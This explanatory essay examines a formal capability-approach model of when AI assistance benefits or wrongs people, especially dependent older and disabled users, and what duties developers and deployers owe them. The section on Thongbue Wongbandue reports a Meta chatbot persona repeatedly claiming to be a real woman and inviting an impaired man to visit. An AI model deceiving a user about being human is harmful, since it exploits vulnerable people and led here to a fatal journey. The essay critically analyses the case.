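A larger Q is not always worth having, for example when it only adds a tenth brand of washing powder. London and Heidari do not measure freedom by Q alone, for reasons they take from Sugden, but judge the options in it from two points of view.

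One of these uses the same list of basic capabilities for everybody. A function r scores how much of each basic capability an option gives the person. With Nussbaum's list, r(b) is a row of ten numbers. The row θ gives the minimum acceptable level of each. (London and Heidari let θ vary with c, so that a profound disability can lower a minimum.) The sign ≽ means "at least as high on every item", and the options that meet every minimum form a smaller set:

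Q* = { b in Q : r(b) ≽ θ }

London and Heidari call Q* the person's "real freedom". Their meaning is narrower than the usual one, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the phrase for capabilities in general.

An option belongs to Q* only if it meets every minimum. Suppose there are only two capabilities, bodily health and control over one's environment, each scored from 0 to 4 with a minimum of 2. When the woman cooks alone, she often burns the food or forgets to eat it, but she decides everything herself, so this option scores (1, 3). When her daughter orders her meals, she eats well but has almost no say, so this option scores (3, 1). She can reach either minimum, but no single option meets both, so her Q* is empty.

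London and Heidari hold that everyone is entitled to a Q* with something in it. They don't derive this from any particular view of the good life. People who disagree about how to live still share an interest in being able to form a plan, follow it and change it, and nobody can do that without a basic minimum. This leads to their first requirement for a morally permissible interaction, in which the prime (′) marks a set as it stands afterwards:

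Condition 1: if Q* ≠ ∅, then Q*′ ≠ ∅.

The condition forbids taking away a person's last option that meets every minimum. London and Heidari regard a breach as a serious moral wrong. They deliberately keep the condition weak, so an interaction may shrink Q* as long as one member remains. A rule against any shrinkage would forbid a man's move into sheltered housing if it meant losing his garden, even if he gained company.

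### Considered values and maximal life plans

Q* does not show how well a life is going for the person living it. London and Heidari compare a writer who wants long, quiet hours at a computer with someone who works only for the money and is happiest camping and fishing. The two might have the same options but rank them quite differently.

The second point of view is the person's own. A function v scores each option b against each of the person's goals, so for someone who cares about career and family, v(b) is a pair of numbers. These scores represent the person's considered values, which they hold when well informed and reflecting. Any other preferences they might act on, including passing wants, are represented by u. Acting on u is harmless when the choice is trivial, such as which pencil to pick. When the choice matters and u conflicts with v, London and Heidari call acting on u a breakdown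 in agency.

Sen's version of v gave each option a single number. London and Heidari use a row of numbers because some people don't think that all their goals can be traded against one another on one scale. The sign ≻ means "at least as high on every item and higher on one". A person's maximal life plans are the options that no other available option beats in this sense:

M(Q, v) = { b in Q : no b′ in Q has v(b′) ≻ v(b) }

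If the woman's own goals are health and control, scored as before, then both of her options are in M. Cooking alone is better for control and her daughter's orders are better for health, so neither option beats the other.

*A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) keeps the single number. It values a person's whole set of capabilities by the best result that any of them would bring, which makes it easy to say what a new bus line is worth to a particular resident. But the number may not show a shortage. If the value of an option were health plus control, the woman's two options would both score 4, and so would a life of perfect meals in which she decided nothing, at (4, 0). The number also doesn't reflect some losses of freedom. If two residents both like Sundays at home best, their sets of capabilities would have the same value even if only one of them could go out.

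M has a milder form of the second problem. If staying at home is better than going out on every one of a resident's goals, going out is not in M, and the requirement that protects M does not protect it:

Condition 2: for every b in M(Q, v), there is a b′ in Q′ with v(b′) ≽ v(b).

This means that for each of the best lives the person could have chosen before, she must still have one afterwards that is at least as good by her own values. Suppose the daughter is worried about fire and removes the cooker. The woman can still eat ordered meals, but nothing left in Q′ gives her as much control as cooking did. If control is one of her goals, the removal breaks Condition 2.

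M usually lies inside Q*, because most people's plans depend on their health, safety and relationships, but it doesn't have to. Some people find so much fulfilment in a job that they work far longer hours than society requires and fall below a minimum for rest. London and Heidari would respect that choice if the person is really free to stop, but they treat the same hours as a wrong to be put right if the person has no alternative. This applies Sen's contrast between fasting and starving to work.

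The assistant has to estimate v, which is hard. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) avoids the estimate. Its measure of a person's power, also inspired by Sen, is the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, whichever of them the person actually has. The paper's working hypothesis is that an AI system could be both safe and useful without any information about people's goals, and it leaves the empirical tests to a companion paper. An assistant built this way could not misread the woman's values. But the measure alone would give it no reason to prioritize cooking, which she may love, over an activity she would never take up.

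### Three grades of benefit

An interaction can be permissible without doing anyone any good. London and Heidari define benefit through a general notion of improving a set of options. An interaction improves S to S′, under a scoring w, if it passes two tests:

- No loss: for every b in S there is a b′ in S′ with w(b′) ≽ w(b).
- Some gain: for some b in S there is a b′ in S′ with w(b′) ≻ w(b).

The three grades of benefit apply these tests to different sets and scorings.

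| Grade | S (before) | S′ (after) | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak benefit (Definition 3) | Q | Q′ | u |
| Assistance through real freedom (Definition 4) | Q* | Q*′ | r |
| Assistance through life plans (Definition 5) | M(Q, v) | Q′ | v |

A product provides a weak benefit when it improves a person's options by the standard of some passing want. A smart speaker that plays music without a phone can provide a weak benefit, though for many owners it does nothing for any plan they care about. London and Heidari observe that nearly every product provides a weak benefit to somebody, which lets sellers suggest that the benefit is greater than it is.

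In the model, the word "assistance" applies only to the other two grades. Assistance through real freedom improves the options that meet every minimum. Examples include AI systems that find people in collapsed buildings or plan routes for relief supplies after an earthquake. Assistance through life plans improves the best lives available to a person, judged by the person's own values. Generative AI could do this for a small-business owner who can't afford custom software and wants help with web pages and marketing.

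London and Heidari also discuss cooking. An older person in the earliest stage of decline may be above every minimum yet be losing what they value most. Planning meals, keeping to a budget and remembering what is already in the cupboard all become harder. A system would support this person if it drew up an appetising plan, kept the ingredients in stock and helped with the steps. The model can count this help whether the user cooks for creative pleasure or only to stay independent, because v assigns value to means as well as ends.

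This definition is stricter than the one in an earlier formal model by Newman and colleagues (2022), in which a robot and a human work towards a goal the human has set. London and Heidari object that the goal might be trivial and that the earlier definition omits the person's rights and well-being.

### Two assistants in one kitchen

Now suppose the woman can choose between two AI systems. One orders food for her and chooses more nutritious meals than her daughter does. The other prompts her through each step of cooking, much as the CrossSense glasses guided Carole Greig through making tea. She keeps her old options with either system.

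| Option | Health | Control | Meets both minimums of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She cooks alone | 1 | 3 | No |
| Her daughter orders | 3 | 1 | No |
| An assistant orders | 4 | 1 | No |
| An assistant prompts each step | 3 | 3 | Yes |

The ordering assistant adds (4, 1) and leaves Q* empty. The prompting assistant adds (3, 3), so Q* now has a member and the woman has what London and Heidari say everyone is entitled to. They write that the most significant benefits are those that bring someone above a threshold they could not reach before. Prompting should therefore be a clear case of assistance through real freedom.

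As written, Definition 4 excludes it. The test for some gain needs a member of the original Q* for the new option to beat. The original Q* is empty, so there is no such member, and the test fails whatever the assistant adds. (The test for no loss is trivially true, since she had nothing in Q* to lose.)

The fault affects ordinary cases too. A person whose Q* has even one member can already reach every minimum, so nobody can help them cross a threshold. As long as the thresholds stay the same, a person can cross one for the first time only if their Q* was empty, and then the definition can't be satisfied. London and Heidari require the comparison in Definition 4 to register at least threshold crossings, but it only compares members of Q* with members of Q*′, all of which are already above the thresholds.

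London and Heidari almost certainly meant to count going from no options to one as an improvement, because they explain in words that an interaction improves a set if it expands the set. Their formula doesn't match that explanation.

It also errs in the other direction. Suppose a man can have soup or toast and prefers soup. If nothing changes, he still prefers the soup he can have afterwards to the toast he could have before, so both tests are true and doing nothing counts as a weak benefit. Definition 5 avoids this flaw because it starts from M. Nothing in the old option set beats a member of M, so only a new option can produce a gain.

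Condition 1 does not fill the gap, because it applies only to people whose Q* is not empty at the start. London and Heidari acknowledge this in a footnote, where they add a minimal duty not to further impede access to basic capabilities for a person whose Q* starts empty. That duty forbids making the woman worse off but gives no credit for improving her situation.

Definition 5 covers the case only partly. The comparison it requires is always possible, since any finite set of options contains at least one that no other option beats. If the woman's goals are health and control, prompting passes because (3, 3) beats both of her old options. The ordering assistant also passes, because its (4, 1) beats her daughter's (3, 1) and she can still cook alone if she wants to. Both systems therefore count as assistance through life plans, although only one of them brings her up to the minimum.

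The result also depends on what she values. Suppose her goals are singing in her choir and seeing her grandchildren, and dinner makes no difference to either. All four options then have the same v, so prompting yields no gain and is at most a weak benefit, the same grade as the smart speaker. London and Heidari could reply that this is rare, because v counts the means to a person's goals and nearly every plan needs a reasonably healthy person to carry it out. That is probably true of most people, but it is a poor defence of the definition, since the minimums are supposed to hold whatever a person's idea of a good life. Sen's argument from adaptation applies here too, because v may give no weight to a dinner that she has slowly stopped caring about.

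(In one detail the manuscript is hard to interpret. Definition 5 uses a comparison that depends on θ, but θ concerns basic capabilities while v scores personal goals. The analysis here uses the ordinary comparison, which fits London and Heidari's explanation in words.)

These formulas and the faulty wording of Definition 4 described here come from the 2023 manuscript. London and Heidari (2024) later published the model in the journal *Minds and Machines*, again with two necessary conditions for permissible interaction and two sufficient conditions for meaningful benefit.

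### A repair

The smallest repair is to add a clause that also counts an interaction as assistance if Q* = ∅ and Q*′ ≠ ∅. This classifies both kitchen assistants correctly, but it does not count partial progress. If a man's only option is (0, 0) and he gains the option (3, 1), he has crossed the threshold for health, but the interaction would not count as assistance because he is still below the threshold for control.

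A better repair caps every score at its minimum. For each basic capability k, let

t_k(b) = min( r_k(b), θ_k )

so that anything above the minimum counts as just reaching it. Then apply Definition 5 with t in place of v. An interaction assists someone through their basic capabilities if

- for every b in M(Q, t) there is a b′ in Q′ with t(b′) ≽ t(b), and
- for some b in M(Q, t) there is a b′ in Q′ with t(b′) ≻ t(b).

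With caps of 2, cooking alone scores (1, 2), while her daughter's orders and the assistant's orders both score (2, 1). The ordering assistant therefore adds nothing, because all the extra health it provides is above the minimum. Prompting scores (2, 2), which beats both old options, so it counts as assistance. Helping the man who goes from (0, 0) to (3, 1) now counts too, because his capped score rises to (2, 1).

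Once someone has an option that meets every minimum, its capped score is θ, the maximum. Any further help can then be measured only by M(Q, v). This fits London and Heidari's view that, for a person above all the thresholds, the relevant test is generally the effect on their life plans.

The requirement in the first bullet point can also replace Condition 1. The two are equivalent for a person whose Q* has a member. If Q* is empty, the requirement formalizes the duty from the footnote. It would forbid the daughter from removing the cooker even if the woman did not count control among her goals, because no remaining option matches the capped values (1, 2) of cooking alone.

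The repair has two drawbacks. Someone has to score options below the minimum by degree, whereas Q* needs only a yes or no for each capability. The repair also doesn't allow trade-offs between capabilities. If a person has (0, 2) and (2, 0) and gains (1, 1), the new option beats neither of the old ones, so it doesn't count as an improvement. Many people would prefer two small shortfalls to a complete lack of something important. To count the new option as progress, the model would need weights for the different capabilities, and London and Heidari chose rows of numbers partly to avoid such trade-offs.

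### How help can become control

The same symbols describe ways of wronging someone. In each of them another party brings a person to live by that party's goals instead of their own v. London and Heidari call the general case domination. Their more specific forms differ in motive and method:

- In unjustified paternalism, the other party means well but has not met the criteria for overriding a competent adult's choice.
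- In exploitation, the other party wants a material gain for itself or a third party.
- Coercion works by force, or by threatening to make the person's options worse.
- Deception works through information, for example by hiding an option or misrepresenting its value.

One device can involve unjustified paternalism, coercion and deception. A son who values his mother's safety above her privacy installs a monitor that reports to him, although she would put privacy first. This is unjustified paternalism. If she accepts it because she fears that he will otherwise stop helping her, he has also coerced her. If he conceals how much it records, he has deceived her. Dependent users are especially exposed to pressure to accept a device, because the people who choose their technology are often the people they can't risk upsetting.

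Exploitation is harder to capture in the model. An exploitative offer can be unfair even if it adds an option that the person accepts freely and with full information. London and Heidari say that such an offer breaks Condition 1 because the minimum for affiliation includes fair treatment as an equal. But adding an option cannot by itself empty Q*, so their argument works only if the unfair treatment also lowers affiliation in all the person's other options.

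The gap in Condition 1 matters here as well. Suppose a company treats the woman and her healthy neighbour so unfairly that each drops below the minimum for affiliation. This empties the neighbour's Q*, which is a serious wrong. The woman's Q* was already empty because of her meals, so Condition 1 does not apply to her. The theory would therefore give the least protection to the people who already have the least in life. The version with capped scores removes this difference because it counts a further drop in affiliation even if the person was already short of something else.

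### What the model leaves out

London and Heidari restrict the model to adults competent to decide for themselves. Many people with physical disabilities or early dementia meet this description, at least for everyday choices such as what to eat. The restriction excludes many people in the later stages of dementia, who depend most on help. London and Heidari mention that proxies should decide for them as they would have decided themselves, but do not include this in the formulas.

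London and Heidari also treat c and v as fixed and look only at the time of the interaction. The kitchen scores therefore can't show whether the woman would cook better or worse after a year of prompts. The model also provides no grounds for objecting to an assistant that changes her values, for example by persuading her to care only about convenience until ordering looks like the best way to advance her plans. They note that the choice of time span is itself an ethical question and leave it open.

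The model considers one person at a time. The daughter has her own option set, and the prompting assistant may free her evenings or fill them with calls about error messages. London and Heidari do not say whose claims come first when one person's gain is another's loss. They also do not assume that technology is the best remedy. The woman's dinners might improve through a device (a change in X), practice with an occupational therapist (a change in c) or a lunch club at the village hall (a change in s). They regard every choice between such measures as an ethical question.

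London and Heidari say they don't intend for developers to turn the formulas into code that an assistant would use to check its own conduct, and they expect serious technical and ethical difficulties for anyone who tries. They offer the model as a common vocabulary for engineers and ethicists. It can help a design team notice that a food-ordering service gives its users too little control, but the team still has to find out what r and v are for real people.

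Both conditions apply to the actions of people and systems, not their omissions. Suppose a company sells the woman the prompting assistant and withdraws it two years later, when she has no other way to meet both minimums. The withdrawal empties her Q* and breaks Condition 1. A competitor that never offered to help her, though it could have done so just as cheaply, breaks neither condition. London and Heidari say that everyone is entitled to a nonempty Q*, but their conditions don't assign anyone the duty to provide it.

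## Who owes support, and why

Nussbaum gives governments the job of securing the ten capabilities. If a woman with dementia can't get a proper dinner, her complaint is first against the state, which can raise taxes and pay for home care. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum also wrote that multinational companies share responsibility for promoting capabilities in the countries where they operate. Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that power can itself create an obligation. In his account, a mother has reason to help her child because she can do things for the child that the child can't do alone, not because the two have made a bargain.

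These remarks are too general to tell a company what it owes a particular user. A more specific argument starts from the user's reliance:

1. People are entitled to basic capabilities.
2. Whoever takes control of the means to a capability takes on duties about it.
3. An assistant on which a user relies for medicine, money or contact with other people has such control.
4. So the assistant's makers and deployers owe the user protection of that capability.

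A deployer is a business or institution that offers the assistant to users, such as a care company that builds its service on another firm's model.

### Does an entitlement bind a company?

Accepting premise 1 doesn't settle who owes people what they are entitled to. Some entitlements, such as schooling, seem to be claims on the state alone, but protection from harm seems to be a claim on others too. Similarly, the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) give states a duty to protect human rights and companies a responsibility to respect them even where the state is failing to do its part.

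The argument might even hold without premise 1. A pharmacist who fills a customer's pill organiser has to do it carefully, whether or not one accepts Nussbaum's list. The premise is still useful for ranking kinds of reliance. Someone may rely on an assistant as completely for film recommendations as for help with heart tablets, but only the help with tablets affects a basic capability.

### Does control create duties?

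The political theorist Robert Goodin defended something close to premise 2 in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985). He argued that special responsibilities, such as a doctor's to a patient, come from vulnerability rather than from promises and agreements, as people often assume. If one person's interests depend on what another person does, the other has a responsibility to protect those interests, and it grows with the difference their actions can make. On this view, a company whose missed reminder could put a user in hospital has a responsibility to that user even if it never agreed to one.

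This principle may imply obligations where there are none. Suppose a man with severe asthma decides whether to go out by checking a pollen website that a stranger runs as a hobby. His health depends on her keeping it up to date, but she has never heard of him, and it would be odd to say that she wrongs him by going on holiday.

Fiduciary law offers a narrower basis for premise 2. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a solicitor, must put another person's interests before their own. English courts usually look for an undertaking to act for the other person in a relationship of trust. The hobbyist has given no such undertaking, but a company that advertises its device as a way never to miss a tablet has come quite close to giving one.

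In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed that online companies should count as "information fiduciaries" towards the people whose data they hold. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that the directors of such companies already owe loyalty to shareholders, who may profit when users spend longer online. Their objection applies most strongly to an assistant funded by advertising. A subscription removes that conflict but gives the company a reason to make leaving difficult.

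The most defensible version of premise 2 draws on both accounts. A company takes on duties if it invited people to rely on it for a basic capability, or if it could see that they were doing so and carried on. This excludes the hobbyist but includes the maker of a general chatbot whose records would show that thousands of people use it to keep track of their medicines. The test has to be what the company could see, because otherwise a company could avoid the duty by not checking how people use its product.

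### Does the assistant have control?

London and Heidari point out that relying on an AI system for something critical is high-stakes even for a person who is otherwise healthy and safe, because any fault in the system can now affect them. Ratti and Graves describe AI tools as bottlenecks that people have to go through to achieve their functionings. Neither observation shows that every assistant controls its user's capabilities.

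In Goodin's account of dependency, a dependent person is open to exploitation when four conditions all hold: the other party has more power, the person needs what it supplies to protect a vital interest, they can't get it elsewhere, and the other party can decide whether to supply it. A phone that tells a user when to take her tablets doesn't meet the third condition if she also has a clock and an attentive neighbour. An assistant that holds her banking passwords and screens her calls may meet all four.

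Control can also grow while the product stays the same. Suppose an assistant gives two pill reminders a day and fails one time in a hundred, or about seven times a year. If a neighbour also checks the pill box and catches nine in ten of these failures, the user misses fewer than one dose a year. If the neighbour stops checking because the assistant works so well, the user misses about seven. Premise 3 is therefore true of some assistants from the first day and of others only after they have displaced other help.

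The argument also has a gap, because premise 3 gives control to the assistant while the conclusion gives the duty to companies. It needs a further premise, that control exercised through a product belongs to whoever decides how the product works. Companies may reply that a language model can behave in ways nobody chose. But they chose to release it, and they can change it or take it off the market, which its users can't.

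### Three duties

"Protection" could mean quite different things, and three duties are worth separating:

- **The threshold duty:** not to push a person below the minimum level of a basic capability.
- **The life-plan duty:** not to close off the lives a person would choose by their own considered values.
- **The duty of positive help:** to make a person able to do or be more than before.

The threshold and life-plan duties correspond to London and Heidari's two conditions for a permissible interaction. The life-plan duty is based on an entitlement to pursue any reasonable plan that does not interfere with other people's basic entitlements.

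The threshold duty applies to every commercial product, including a toaster, and doesn't depend on the argument from reliance. Reliance changes what the duty requires. A company does not usually harm a stranger by doing nothing. But once the neighbour has stopped checking the pill box, a device that stops working leaves the user with no reminder at all. For any task the device has taken over, the company must therefore test the device, tell someone when it breaks, and keep a fallback ready, including for when the company withdraws the product.

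Taken literally, the life-plan duty is too strict for commerce. When a cinema closes, one of its regulars may lose the best way available to her to spend a Friday evening, but the owner has not wronged her. A workable version would forbid a company to close off people's plans by deceit or pressure, or by exploiting its control over something they can't do without. London and Heidari give the example of a firm that controls access to job vacancies as they move online, and could demand more and more personal data in return for that access. Similarly, the maker of an assistant that manages a disabled man's letters and calls could demand the right to record him in return for access to his friends.

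It would be unreasonable to give a company a general duty of positive help merely because it sells someone a product. Under such a duty, the makers of glasses that guide people through making tea would also owe their customers company, exercise and decent housing, and other firms would have good reason to stay out of the market. The state can spread such costs over everybody. A company owes positive help only where it sold the product as providing that help, or where it has taken over a task on which a basic capability now depends. A company that advertises a device as keeping people independent should be able to show that it does. The maker of a shopping app doesn't need such evidence if it never made that claim.

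Designers can still aim to do more than duty requires. Ratti and Graves describe their proposal as soft ethics, by which they mean guidance for practitioners' daily work that goes beyond legal compliance. Much of the positive help an assistant can give also belongs in this category.

### Model, developer, deployer and carer

Users experience the duties through the model's behaviour, but the model is poorly suited to bear them. It can't recall a faulty device, pay compensation or send a nurse, and philosophers dispute whether it makes sense to blame a model. Instructions to a model are better understood as one way for the developer to carry out its own duty.

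| Party | What it controls | What it owes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training, and which protections a deployer can switch off | A model that does not deceive or manipulate users, tested with people who depend on help |
| Deployer | Who the customers are, the assistant's persona, its alerts and the staff behind it | Accurate information to the model about its users, and a person who responds when it fails |
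| Carer | Daily arrangements in the home | Ordinary care and attention to alerts, but not an audit of the software |

The deployer's knowledge matters a good deal because a model may lack information about whom it is serving. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) notes that a model inside another firm's application cannot determine whether there is an end user separate from that firm, so it can't reasonably be expected to detect that the end user has dementia.

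One risk of dividing the work is that the developer assumes a carer is checking, while the carer assumes the device works. Goodin's principle is that when several parties could protect someone by acting together, they share a responsibility to organise a scheme for doing so. For an assistant that handles medicines, that might be as simple as a written agreement about who receives alerts at night.

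### What Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its document on 29 October 2026. The new version, introduced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the value of human agency is about making people better at grasping their situation, reaching their own decisions and carrying them out. The value of care asks a model to consider the circumstances of anyone its answers affect.

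That definition of agency is close to a duty of positive help, and closer to the capability approach than to preference satisfaction. Its weakness is that OpenAI added the guidance on agency as defaults, and in the 2025 version a developer could override many defaults on the user's behalf. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges that the hierarchy of instructions is fundamentally unchanged. He also reports no change to the red lines, which prohibit using the models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy.

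In 2025 OpenAI defended giving developers broad latitude by predicting that developers who restricted their users too much would be less competitive in an open market. This prediction is weakest for dependent users. A woman whose assistant holds her passwords, medication schedule and friends' phone numbers can't easily switch to a competitor, and she may not realise she has a reason to.

The new Spec also warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. The model should raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, without treating its prediction of the user's decision as the decision. This is sound advice for most adults, but it assumes the user can reflect with some help. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Helping a user whose understanding fluctuates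 is one such case.

OpenAI's most concrete step on reliance addresses emotional reliance. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports new benchmarks for it alongside tests on mental health. Search Engine Journal gives the definition as signs of an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. The model is trained to respond by encouraging contact with other people and professional help. Encouragement is not enough for someone who has friends but can no longer manage the telephone. An assistant that placed the call would do more for that person's capability to stay in touch with them. The definition also leaves out practical reliance, such as a man's dependence on the system to read his bank letters.

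*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) treats reliance on Claude, Anthropic's model, as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. The document says Claude should consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as the immediate request, and should not foster engagement or reliance that doesn't serve the person. A deployer can restrict what Claude helps with but may not turn it against its users. Whatever the deployer's instructions, Claude should point people to emergency services when a life is at risk.

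The reflection test works well for a man who can't use his hands and dictates his letters, since he can say that he endorses the arrangement. It gives less guidance when the user's judgement is declining. A family also can't assume that a specialised care product comes with the commitments in Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*. On the page that carries the document, the company acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it, and that some models built for specialised uses don't fully fit it.

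Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has accepted a fiduciary's duty of loyalty. OpenAI comes closest in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), where it says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit rather than for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. A commentary on Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, raises the question of how loyalty to Anthropic would affect Claude's dealings with users who want to compare it with competitors. A dependent user might need that comparison if another company's device would suit her better.

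These commitments are evidence of what the companies think they owe, but on their own they give users nothing to enforce. The companies can also rewrite them. OpenAI's October revision dropped sections on loving humanity and being curious, a change Mowshowitz regrets.

### Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act

European law is enforceable but narrower. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities. A breach has four elements:

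- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
- The objective or the effect is to distort the person's behaviour materially.
- This causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator doesn't have to prove that the company intended to distort behaviour, because an effect on behaviour is enough.

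The provision enforces part of the threshold duty. It covers the life-plan duty only where the harm is significant, and it requires no positive help. It would not normally cover a medicine reminder that fails, because the failure exploits nobody. Its list of vulnerabilities also omits reliance. A healthy man who can no longer run his finances without an assistant is vulnerable, but not because of his age, a disability or, in most cases, his social or economic situation.

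### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey whose thinking had been impaired since a stroke years earlier. He had been messaging "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta, on Facebook Messenger. The chatbot flirted with him, repeatedly told him it was a real woman, and gave him an address in New York, inviting him to visit its apartment there. He had told it, in garbled messages, that he had had a stroke and was confused. One evening in March he packed a suitcase and hurried off to catch a train, although his family tried to stop him. He fell near a car park, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

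The chat carried a notice that AI generated the messages. Horwitz also obtained internal Meta standards, which did not prevent chatbots from telling users they were real or proposing to meet them. Meta declined to comment on the death.

The argument from reliance hardly applies to Wongbandue's case. His whole exchange with the persona ran to about a thousand words, and he did not depend on it for medicine, money or contact with his family. The case falls under the duties that the maker of any product has.

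A night journey to another city was plainly dangerous for a man who had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood, and his only reason to make it was a false invitation. That is a strong case for a breach of the threshold duty, although Meta could say that the persona did not cause the fall, which might have happened on any errand. London and Heidari's formal condition doesn't quite fit the case, because it concerns the options a person has before choosing, and the man could still have stayed at home. Their account of deception fits better. They warned that language models can lead users to believe that a system has feelings, and then to act on its output against their own informed interests.

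The persona would have breached the life-plan duty even if the man had arrived safely. He set out to meet a woman who did not exist, and no considered plan of his could have included that. The notice about AI does little to excuse this, because a confused man had to weigh one line of standard text against a companion that kept contradicting it.

Meta owed him a correction because anyone who creates a danger has to try to remove it. A plain message that there was no Billie and no apartment might have been enough. Meta had not sold him a care service, so it did not owe him general help with his social life. Responsibility is unusually easy to assign in this case because Meta developed the model, ran the service and designed the persona. His family could plead with him but could not control what the chatbot sent.

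Anthropic's constitution forbids Claude to deceive users into thinking that they are talking to a human, so the same conduct would have breached it. The European prohibition did not apply in New Jersey. If he had lived in the EU, most of its elements would have been fairly easy to argue, because he was impaired after a stroke, made a journey he would not otherwise have made, and died. Exploitation would have been harder to argue, because Meta could have answered that the persona flirted with everybody in the same way and took no advantage of his condition. That answer would have been much weaker once he had mentioned the stroke, because the invitation still stood and the chat already contained evidence that he was confused.

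## Which capabilities count, how much is enough, and severe cognitive disability

A company can't carry out the threshold duty until somebody has decided which capabilities the duty covers and what the minimum is for each. Nussbaum and Sen disagree about who should decide.

### One list or many

In *The Central Capabilities*, a chapter of *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) calls her ten capabilities a proposal that anyone may contest. Critics must argue about what a life worthy of human dignity requires, and the quality of their arguments matters more than the number of supporters, because existing preferences may be distorted. She defends including play, for example, by pointing to women who come home from a paid job to do all the housework and caring, which leaves them no time for friends or politics. She keeps the ten headings the same everywhere but lets each nation specify them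 in its own constitutional law and set its own minimums, within limits.

Sen has always declined to write a list of the capabilities that count. Robeyns (2017), in *Critiques and Debates*, resolves part of the dispute by separating the capability approach from the particular theories built on it. A poverty survey and a theory of justice need different selections, so no single list could serve the whole approach. On her reading, Sen accepts that each application needs a selection, but he doesn't think theory alone can settle it. The people a policy will affect should decide which capabilities count for that policy.

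If a company sells the same assistant to older people in Sweden, India and the United States and adopts Nussbaum's list, its testers can check the same ten headings in each country. A local manager can't drop women's control over money because husbands there expect to handle it. But the headings are too abstract to guide a product. For example, it is unclear whether an 80-year-old's control over her environment includes hiding her bank balance from the son she lives with. Nussbaum leaves such details to each nation, and she notes that the world has no government to supply them. A company with one global product would probably supply them itself, in instructions that few users ever see.

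Sen's method has the opposite problem, because it relies on public reasoning, and customers scattered across three continents never meet to deliberate. Buying a device doesn't show what they think it should protect.

Participatory selection is a middle way. In *Envisioning Communities*, Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) propose that communities affected by an AI project join it as partners and say which capabilities they want from it, with their input taking priority throughout. They criticise the habit of maximising total benefit, comparing it to a machine-learning model that does well on the largest group in its data and badly on the rest. They also note that an earlier proposal for AI in health care relied on Nussbaum's list without asking patients which capabilities they wanted.

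The company could treat the ten headings as a minimum and let panels of users and carers in each country decide what they mean there and which to work on first. People who have learned to expect little may ask a panel for little, and the minimum limits the harm this does. The panels keep designers in one city from guessing what privacy means in another.

Panels work badly for people who can't take part in a discussion. Designers can still bring a prototype to a woman who doesn't speak and watch what she reaches for. With disabled children, they would also have to separate what the child enjoys from what the parents hope for.

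### Sesha Kittay and the single list

In *Frontiers of Justice*, Nussbaum tests her minimum levels of capability on people who may never reach them. *Disability and the Social Contract* (Silvers and Stein, 2007) summarises her discussion of Sesha, who has cerebral palsy and a severe intellectual disability and is the daughter of the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay. Sesha loves pretty dresses, dancing to music in her wheelchair and returning her parents' hugs. She is capable of affection and play, but Nussbaum thinks practical reason is probably beyond her. Nussbaum contrasts her with Jamie Bérubé, a witty boy with Down syndrome who is likely to find a job and take part in civic life.

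Nussbaum keeps the same list of capabilities and minimums for people with and without cognitive disabilities. People who need more help to reach a minimum should get more, even if they will never repay the cost. A shorter list for people with disabilities would tempt governments to call a goal impossible when it is only expensive.

The history of Down syndrome supports her caution. Forty years before *Cognitive Disabilities and the Scope of Contractualist Justice* (Wong, 2008), doctors predicted that babies with the condition would never walk, talk or dress themselves. Many families ignored the advice to put them in institutions, and some of those children grew up to act on television, play several instruments or marry. Wong also cites an American study in which white people with Down syndrome lived to about 50 on average and black people to about 25, which suggests that much of what looks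 like a biological limit is social. Her example of a man who wrote college-level papers through facilitated communication is weaker, because a helper assists the disabled person to type and researchers dispute who the author is in such cases.

Wong uses this evidence against Nussbaum, who had accused Rawls of excluding people with severe cognitive disabilities when he set the basic principles of justice. Wong replies that Rawls protects everyone with the potential for a sense of justice and a conception of the good, and that "severe" is too unstable a label to show that anyone lacks this potential. However, she extends it even to people in a persistent vegetative state, so having it seems to mean little more than being human. Her evidence is a good reason not to infer the limits of a person's development from a diagnosis, but it doesn't show that nobody has such limits.

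Kittay's objection is more fundamental, because she doesn't think equality should rest on capacities at all. In *Love's Labor* (1999), she bases it on the fact that everyone is "some mother's child", someone whom another person has cared for. By Nussbaum's standard, Sesha cannot live a flourishing human life. Silvers and Stein take this to mean that Sesha is, in that respect, not fully human, which her parents have every reason to resent.

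In her later book, Nussbaum replies that everyone born of human parents and capable of some active striving has equal dignity, whatever level they reach. If their living conditions fall short, their dignity is like a promissory note that nobody has honoured, and the shortfall counts against the conditions, not the person. This is convincing for Jamie, whom a worse school would have failed. It is less convincing for Sesha, because there may be some of the ten capabilities that nobody could have secured for her.

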